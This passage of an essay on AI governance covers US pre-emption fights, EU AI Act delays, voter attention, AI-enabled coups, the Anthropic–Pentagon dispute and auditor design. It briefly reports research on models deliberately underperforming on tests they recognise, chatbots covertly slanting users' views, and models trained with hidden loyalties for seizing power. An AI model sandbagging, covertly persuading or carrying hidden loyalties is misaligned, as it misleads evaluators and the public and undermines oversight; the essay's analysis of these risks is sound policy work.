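The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The compromise had collapsed before the vote, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. It is also uncertain how many ordinary voters had noticed the moratorium. Leicht observes in *Seductive Salience* that the opponents agreed on little except that they disliked Cruz or moratoriums. Still, the industry lost soon after the provision became widely known, as the theory predicts.

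Republicans tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cutting off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order depended on lawsuits and financial pressure.

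Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law.

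Colorado had already backed down from its 2024 act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed, but Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it and local businesses had been fighting it ever since, so the federal government may have sped up a change that was already under way.

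In Congress, the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law on disclosing training data. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. By mid-June, groups representing industry, civil society and labour had all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

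Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill.

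The narrowing fits the theory closely. The sponsors gave up pre-emption on subjects that voters recognise, such as children's safety, but kept it for the technical duties at the centre of the frontier laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

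The Senate draft with a blocking power would also have overridden state AI laws. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September. Stan noted that developers could have challenged a blocking decision in federal court, but the senators hadn't published any text.

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won Congress, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, while a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its own. New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline if the federal law were a ceiling instead.

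Other comparisons are harder. A state law might set a shorter deadline but a smaller fine than the federal law, and a court would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

Trahan may have shifted because of public attention, or because Democrats no longer need to give Republicans as much to get a bill through the House. These explanations are hard to separate, because voters' anger about AI may have contributed to the Democratic victory.

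### Europe postpones its deadlines

The European Union loosened a law it had already passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on major parts of the AI Act. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules had been due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

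Few European voters could have said when those rules were supposed to start, so the theory would predict a result like this. But an official with no sympathy for industry might also have delayed them, because the standards that explain how to comply were late and some countries hadn't yet appointed anyone to enforce the rules.

One change made the act stricter. Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The scandal outraged the public and was front-page news across Europe. Legislators responded by adding a ban on AI tools that make such images, although the same negotiations gave companies more time on a subject few voters followed.

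The many businesses that build or use high-risk systems gained the most from the EU's delay. The EU didn't postpone the duties of frontier developers or the Commission's power to fine them.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans say they want AI regulated, but many doubt that their government can do it. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

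In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. In the same survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The two views are compatible, but a politician may conclude from them that voters won't give politicians much credit for passing an AI law.

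People can also state a preference without being willing to act on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would act. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, showed some of them competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation, and invited them to sign real petitions on Change.org. The arguments moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI. The experiment was about jobs and the economy, so people might react differently to a cyberattack on a hospital.

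### Anger about data centres

Voters have been much less hesitant to oppose data centres. In November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

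Such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already upset people, so these results don't mean that 98% of American communities oppose data centres. Some of the measures were also only advisory. A Bowling Green State University poll from October, which Trapnell cites, is a better guide to opinion across Ohio, and it found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on building new data centres.

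Voters worried mostly about electricity bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that pollution was another concern. Winning candidates made promises that reflected these concerns. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centres worth a projected $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on building data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

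None of this would help Marian Holt decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer that can't build a data center in Defiance, Ohio, can train the same model in another county. If enough states refused data centers, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

Culpepper thinks anger can still lead to good law. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, he says that outrage seldom supplies the details of a policy, but it frightens politicians into acting, which gives people who have spent years on a proposal their chance. His examples include *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpackers, which disgusted the country and pushed Theodore Roosevelt to respond.

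Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win sympathy for meatpacking workers, but its account of the food is what disgusted readers. So in 1906 Congress passed laws on meat inspection and food safety and did very little for the workers. In the same way, anger about electricity bills will probably produce rules about electricity bills, unless an AI disaster gives voters a reason to care about frontier models too.

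Leicht is more pessimistic and thinks that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy depends more on the public mood about the economy and technology companies than on the merits of any proposal. This kind of politics is good enough for blocking a moratorium, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative, but it is dangerous for frontier safety, where a slightly wrong rule could do more harm than good. Leicht would therefore keep frontier safety away from public attention and let experts and companies reach a compromise.

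But companies have little reason to compromise if the public isn't paying attention, and New York's experience suggests that private talks can weaken a strict rule. Leicht partly concedes this, accepting that advocates will reasonably turn to the public if the industry refuses every deal. Combining the two approaches seems more promising than using either alone. Specialists would draft the text early, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have done, and public pressure would make it harder for legislators to weaken it later.

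### How far voters can act as a check

Culpepper expects voters to discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time because public attention is limited. The issues that get attention can change quickly. In a March 2014 poll that Morgan and Ibsen cite, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later the country voted to leave the EU. Attention to AI could fade just as quickly, which is a risk for advocates who count on voters to watch it through several years of lawmaking and enforcement.

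Many important choices are also too small to attract voters' attention. For example, the June draft would have required a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it released a substantially modified model, and would have let the commerce secretary define "substantial". If the secretary defined it narrowly enough, a developer could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one through a dozen updates without publishing a new report.

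AI could also weaken voters as a check by changing what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A developer with a persuasive model and a stake in an AI bill would be tempted to use it to sway voters.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and opinion moved by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

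The effect also depends on how many people each method reaches. If half of all voters used a slanted assistant, average opinion would move by about half a point. Open persuasion would have almost the same effect if it reached only 2% of voters (0.02 × 21 = 0.42). An open campaign is easier to organise and harder to hide, and opponents can answer it with an AI system of their own. Secretly slanting an assistant would be ruinous for a company that got caught. Neither experiment shows that any developer has tried to sway opinion on AI laws, but both suggest that regulators should worry at least as much about open campaigns as about secret ones.

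### Which cases fit

The moratorium is weaker evidence for Culpepper's theory than it looks, because most proposals in Congress fail, whoever supports them. SB 1047's veto and the long deadlock over pre-emption have the same problem, since the side that wanted to block something won each time. The RAISE Act and the EU's delay are better tests because industry had to get legislation changed, and it succeeded both times while few voters were paying attention. The EU's ban on sexualised images is good evidence for the other half of the theory, that business has less influence when voters are paying attention.

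SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 don't fit this pattern well, because both put new duties on developers without much public attention. They suggest that determined sponsors and a divided industry can sometimes get such laws passed without an angry electorate. Colorado is ambiguous, because federal pressure may have mattered as much as business pressure.

The 2027 rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will be a harder test. Voters and state politicians can easily understand a promise to protect state laws, so the theory predicts that floor pre-emption will survive and that developers will have more success with the parts few people read, such as the definition of a serious incident, the scope of the audits and the size of the fines.

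## The danger from governments that are capable but unaccountable

Most of the failings described so far leave governments too weak, slow or dependent to control AI developers. The usual remedies are more money, better staff, stronger legal powers and access to the best models. All of these would be just as useful to a government that wanted to spy on its critics and stay in office permanently.

A hypothetical example shows how giving a government more capacity can do no good on average if it also makes the government less likely to stay accountable. Suppose each unit of state capacity does 1 unit of good while the government answers to the public, and 9 units of harm once it doesn't. If the government has a 95% chance of remaining accountable, the expected benefit of one unit of capacity is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. Doubling capacity would double that benefit if the chance stayed at 95%.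 But new powers can also make opponents easier to silence. If the chance of remaining accountable fell to 90%, the expected benefit of both units would be zero.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe this problem using Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, the Leviathan. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough, but nobody outside it can restrain it. Free countries occupy a narrow corridor between the two, and they stay there only if the state and society gain power at about the same rate.

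The theory doesn't favour a small state, because a government that can't stop a dangerous model is also failing. Such a government can safely become more capable if courts, journalists and opposition parties become stronger at the same time.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats the top 10% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Individuals and companies could use AI to hide money or invent identities until the state lost track of them, moving the country towards the absent Leviathan.

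AI could lead to despotism largely by making surveillance cheaper. Police usually look at camera footage only after somebody reports a crime, because watching it takes hours. An AI system can watch every camera all the time. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officers to use discretion, as when a driver rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction. Tesla's driving software picked up this habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. If a government enforced every minor rule about public gatherings just as strictly, it could make protest almost impossible without passing a new law.

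Some evidence from China already suggests that AI can strengthen a state against its citizens. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. That technology was much cruder than today's AI, but China's government already dominated its society, so the study can't show whether the same tools would let a democratic government do the same.

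*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) plots the paths of twelve countries relative to the corridor, which Acemoglu and Robinson did not do for any country. Four language models scored the power of each country's state and society, decade by decade, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average scores put Britain, France and the United States inside the corridor, and China and Iran on the despotic side.

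These scores stop in 2020, so they are of little use for judging the effects of AI. Songhori also drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so nobody can measure how close the United States is to leaving it. The models had probably been trained on the expert ratings that Songhori used to check them. Even so, for most countries, changes in the models' scores for state power barely correlated with changes in the experts' ratings, although the experts were rating something narrower, the state's control over its territory.

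### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Surveillance makes the state stronger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which citizens lose power because the state stops needing them, even if nobody intends it.

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need explains much of what rulers do for the public. A government that wants a skilled workforce has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator can't treat the public too badly, because soldiers and police officers have family among the public and may refuse to shoot.

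AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' cooperation. Suppose taxes on citizens' work pay for 80% of a government's budget, and a crackdown on dissent makes citizens 10% less productive. The government loses about 8% of its budget. If taxes on AI companies pay for most of the budget and taxes on citizens' work pay for only 10%, the government loses about 1% from the same crackdown. Automated policing and weapons would also reduce the leverage of people who might refuse orders.

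Governments would have good reasons to adopt AI even if every politician were a committed democrat. It could make administration cheaper and faster and reduce petty corruption, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. Elections could then continue but matter less. Politicians would depend on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and a government that could predict and prevent protests would have less to fear from ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that one obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend for a living on a government that no longer depended on them.

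The claim that elections would lose their force is the weakest part of this argument. Retired people don't serve in the army and pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. A group can evidently keep its influence long after the state stops needing its labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect election results, and AI might replace many of those people.

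The main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In the Gulf monarchies, foreigners also do most of the work, as AI would in this scenario. Citizens there receive generous benefits but have little say over who governs.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started keeping more of the profits. Norway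 was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and still is.

This suggests that the effect of AI wealth will depend on who receives it and how strong a country's institutions are beforehand. A democracy would be less like an oil monarchy if its citizens, rather than its government, owned most of its AI companies. But the comparison may also understate the danger, because even an oil monarch needs human guards, and a government with advanced AI might not.

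Other arguments count against the theory. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considered whether people with AI systems that reliably serve them could protect their influence by copying the strategies other AI systems use. This might preserve everyone's current share of influence, but those shares are very unequal. The poorer half of American households own less than 3% of the country's household wealth. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to spread through the economy and that people can remain in control of it. If AI does spread that slowly, voters will have more time to notice the danger and respond.

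Carvalho (2025) describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. That seems fair for the complete scenario, though a partial version, in which voters keep their rights but have less bargaining power, is much easier to imagine.

### Seizing power with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The group might be politicians, military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

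People who seize power have so far needed many others to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out but had not done so. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law.

If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 98% chance of going along with it, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 82%.

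This calculation overstates how reliable human resistance is. It treats each person's decision as independent, but soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace staff who might object with AI systems that obey only the leader. An American president can already dismiss most senior officials, but still has to find people willing to take their places. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty that would remain when armies and government departments adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to out-plan everyone else.

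### AI systems that refuse orders

The proposed safeguards aim to restore some of the obstacles that AI would remove. Independent inspectors could check models for hidden loyalties, armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and legislatures and courts could have access to the same capabilities as the executive. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers already have a similar duty, and American soldiers who commit an obvious crime can't use following orders as a defense.

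But somebody has to define "unlawful". Federal law bars the government from sending troops to polling places unless they are needed to repel armed enemies. A president's lawyers might declare that armed enemies threaten the polls in three cities, and an official might then ask an AI system to plan the deployment. If the system accepts the lawyers' opinion, the safeguard fails when the country most needs it. If it refuses, it imposes its unelected developer's reading of the law. A court could settle the question, but perhaps not before election day.

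For the clearest cases, a legislature could set out in advance a short public list of orders that government AI systems must refuse, such as orders to help cancel an election or defy a final court ruling. For disputed orders, a system could require approval from several officials and send a record to an inspector outside the executive. This would slow down a plot, but also the response to some real emergencies.

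Even a perfect definition of "unlawful" wouldn't help when the dangerous act is legal. A ruling party with a large enough majority can change the law first. Some domestic surveillance is already legal. American agencies, for example, have bought location data from commercial brokers, though they would have needed a warrant to demand similar data from a phone company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

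Anthropic raised this gap in surveillance law during a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that are mostly undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than the public's and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

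In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

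Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and wrote that he would never allow a "woke company" to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. He later explained the charge about approving operations by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a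 December meeting that it would have to call the company for permission to make an exception.

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, as its appeal brief explained (Anthropic, 2026). In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

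On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was relying mainly on a lack of trust. Lin doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

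A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in the other case. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

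Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, despite Lin's ruling.

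### A check on the state or a company overruling it

Anthropic's refusal can be seen as a company's version of an officer refusing a dangerous order. Congress had not set limits on these uses of AI, so Anthropic set its own. On this reading, the punishment is more alarming than the disagreement, because few companies will refuse a government that can ruin them for it. Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals court gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

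But Trump, unlike Amodei, was elected. In the Washington case, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. According to its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier's power to withhold technology or attach conditions to it is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A general can't easily plan around a company that might object halfway through a campaign. Another developer, with different values, might refuse to let its AI help defend an ally that most voters want to defend.

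The extent to which Anthropic was overruling the government depends on whether the Pentagon could buy similar AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, so in practice Anthropic had no veto. For the same reason, its refusal gave Americans little protection from surveillance unless other developers insisted on similar limits. If one developer moved far ahead of its rivals, its contract terms could become national policy, and the objection to unelected executives would be much stronger.

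Anthropic's motives may have been mixed, since it benefits from a reputation for caution. But it also gave the appeals court evidence that the dispute could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

The government's strongest argument is that it has the right to choose its suppliers, which Lin accepted and Anthropic did not contest. Its case is weakest for trying to cut Anthropic off from customers whose dealings with the company were unrelated to the military. The two courts considered different laws and partly different measures, so a reader could accept that the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and still think the wider ban was retaliation.

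Congress could resolve much of the dispute by legislating on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. "All lawful uses" would then be limited by rules that elected legislators chose, rather than by rules from a defence secretary or a chief executive. Someone would still have to check that the military obeyed those rules on classified systems, which Anthropic could not do.

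## Designing public bodies that are harder to capture

Congress can design an AI regulator so that a weak or compromised official does less damage, though it can't guarantee that the regulator will be honest. Governments have tried most of the available designs in other industries, with mixed results.

### Separating promotion from oversight

An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers. From 1954, Congress expected the Atomic Energy Commission to both encourage civilian nuclear power and decide whether reactors were safe. At public hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers questioned its standards for emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved its research and development to another agency.

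The old regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. Later critics complained instead that the NRC was too cautious. It authorised no new power reactors between 1979 and 2011, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that. An agency whose only job is safety takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that reactors produce, so it has good reason to refuse approval. An AI regulator with the same mandate might block useful models for the same reason.

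The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. Some of its staff had improper ties to the industry. The department's inspector general found that one inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The department then split the service into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

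The agency also had too few inspectors. In the Gulf, 55 of them were responsible for about 3,000 offshore facilities, and reorganising the agency did not in itself give them more time. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that restructuring the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Separating conflicting missions removes one reason for officials to overlook violations, but they still need enough colleagues, money and skill to find them.

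### Checks that the company carries out itself

A regulator that lacks experts can use those employed by the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint employees to check designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by roughly 45 FAA staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as in the original design. Important FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided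 how much training airlines' pilots would need.

In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the employees who checked its work for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey suggests that pressure on these employees, whose salaries Boeing paid, was a danger in addition to dishonesty.

Delegation can still work. The FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became far safer, and no government could employ enough engineers to check every part. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints and banned managers from interfering with them.

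Frontier developers already run most of the tests on their own models, so MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, is a useful warning. A regulator might let developers handle routine tests but keep control of tests for dangerous or unfamiliar abilities. Developers would also need to tell it about significant changes made after testing. The regulator could learn little from earlier tests about a model that has since been connected to better hacking tools. To decide which changes are significant, it would need staff who understand the model almost as well as its makers do.

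### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor avoids some of Boeing's problem, but not if the company can choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hired and paid themselves.

The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose 233 factories for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform changed four things:

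1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters improved. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Gujarat adopted random assignment as policy in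 2015.

This evidence is unusually strong, but it can't show which change mattered most because the researchers introduced the first three together. The factories also had a reason to care about accurate readings, since the regulator could shut them down.

Some of this should carry over to AI. Repeating a test is easier with a saved copy of a model than with a factory chimney. Suppose an evaluator would gain $2 million in future business by hiding a bad result, but would lose a licence worth $15 million if caught. If the government repeats 10% of the tests, the evaluator's expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than it would gain. Repeating 20% raises the expected loss to $3 million, which should be enough to deter it.

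Random assignment will probably work less well for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations that can test their models properly. An evaluator assigned to OpenAI this year may hope for a consulting contract from it next year. A fixed fee could also encourage shallow testing of a complicated model, so the government might have to pay by the hour.

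The biggest difference is that engineers agree on how to measure smoke, whereas an AI evaluator may find no danger because the test was poor. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Random assignment makes it harder to buy an evaluator's silence, but it doesn't help an honest evaluator detect this underperformance.

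Current federal policy resembles Gujarat's old system in that companies hire their own auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for Pentagon-funded assessors would avoid that conflict of interest. The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the government's process for clearing cloud services, in which federal agencies make the final decision. But in FedRAMP the cloud company normally pays the assessor. The government should keep the final decision with agencies and pay the assessors itself.

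### Triggers fixed in advance

Rules can also limit an official's discretion. In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, this helps because an official with no discretion has no decisions to sell.

Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to restrict a bank's activities as its capital falls below set levels. At the lowest level, they generally have 90 days to close it. These triggers were meant to stop officials from giving failing banks one more chance. In 2011 the GAO found that the triggers had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's reported capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble. A trigger based on AI incidents would have the same weakness.

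Mehta proposes a version for AI systems that developers use internally. One of its measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying three quantities:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with a compute score of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.1 has an exposure of 8. If the developer connects it to most of the company's systems, raising its reach to 0.6, its exposure rises to 48, and the developer must add safeguards such as isolating the model from networks or paying for more independent audits.

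A developer could game this score by calling a model isolated, since a reach of zero makes the score zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for powerful models and requires a new score whenever the reach changes. Another measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent experts with full access. A developer could inflate that figure by repeatedly paying for the same attack, so Mehta suggests discounting repeated work.

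Someone still has to choose the weights. Mehta also borrows "guided discretion" from bank regulation, under which the coordinator must respond publicly to a standard warning indicator but decides how much to tighten the rules. The banking precedent is not encouraging, because American regulators have been able to demand extra capital during booms since 2016, yet by the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had never set that requirement above zero.

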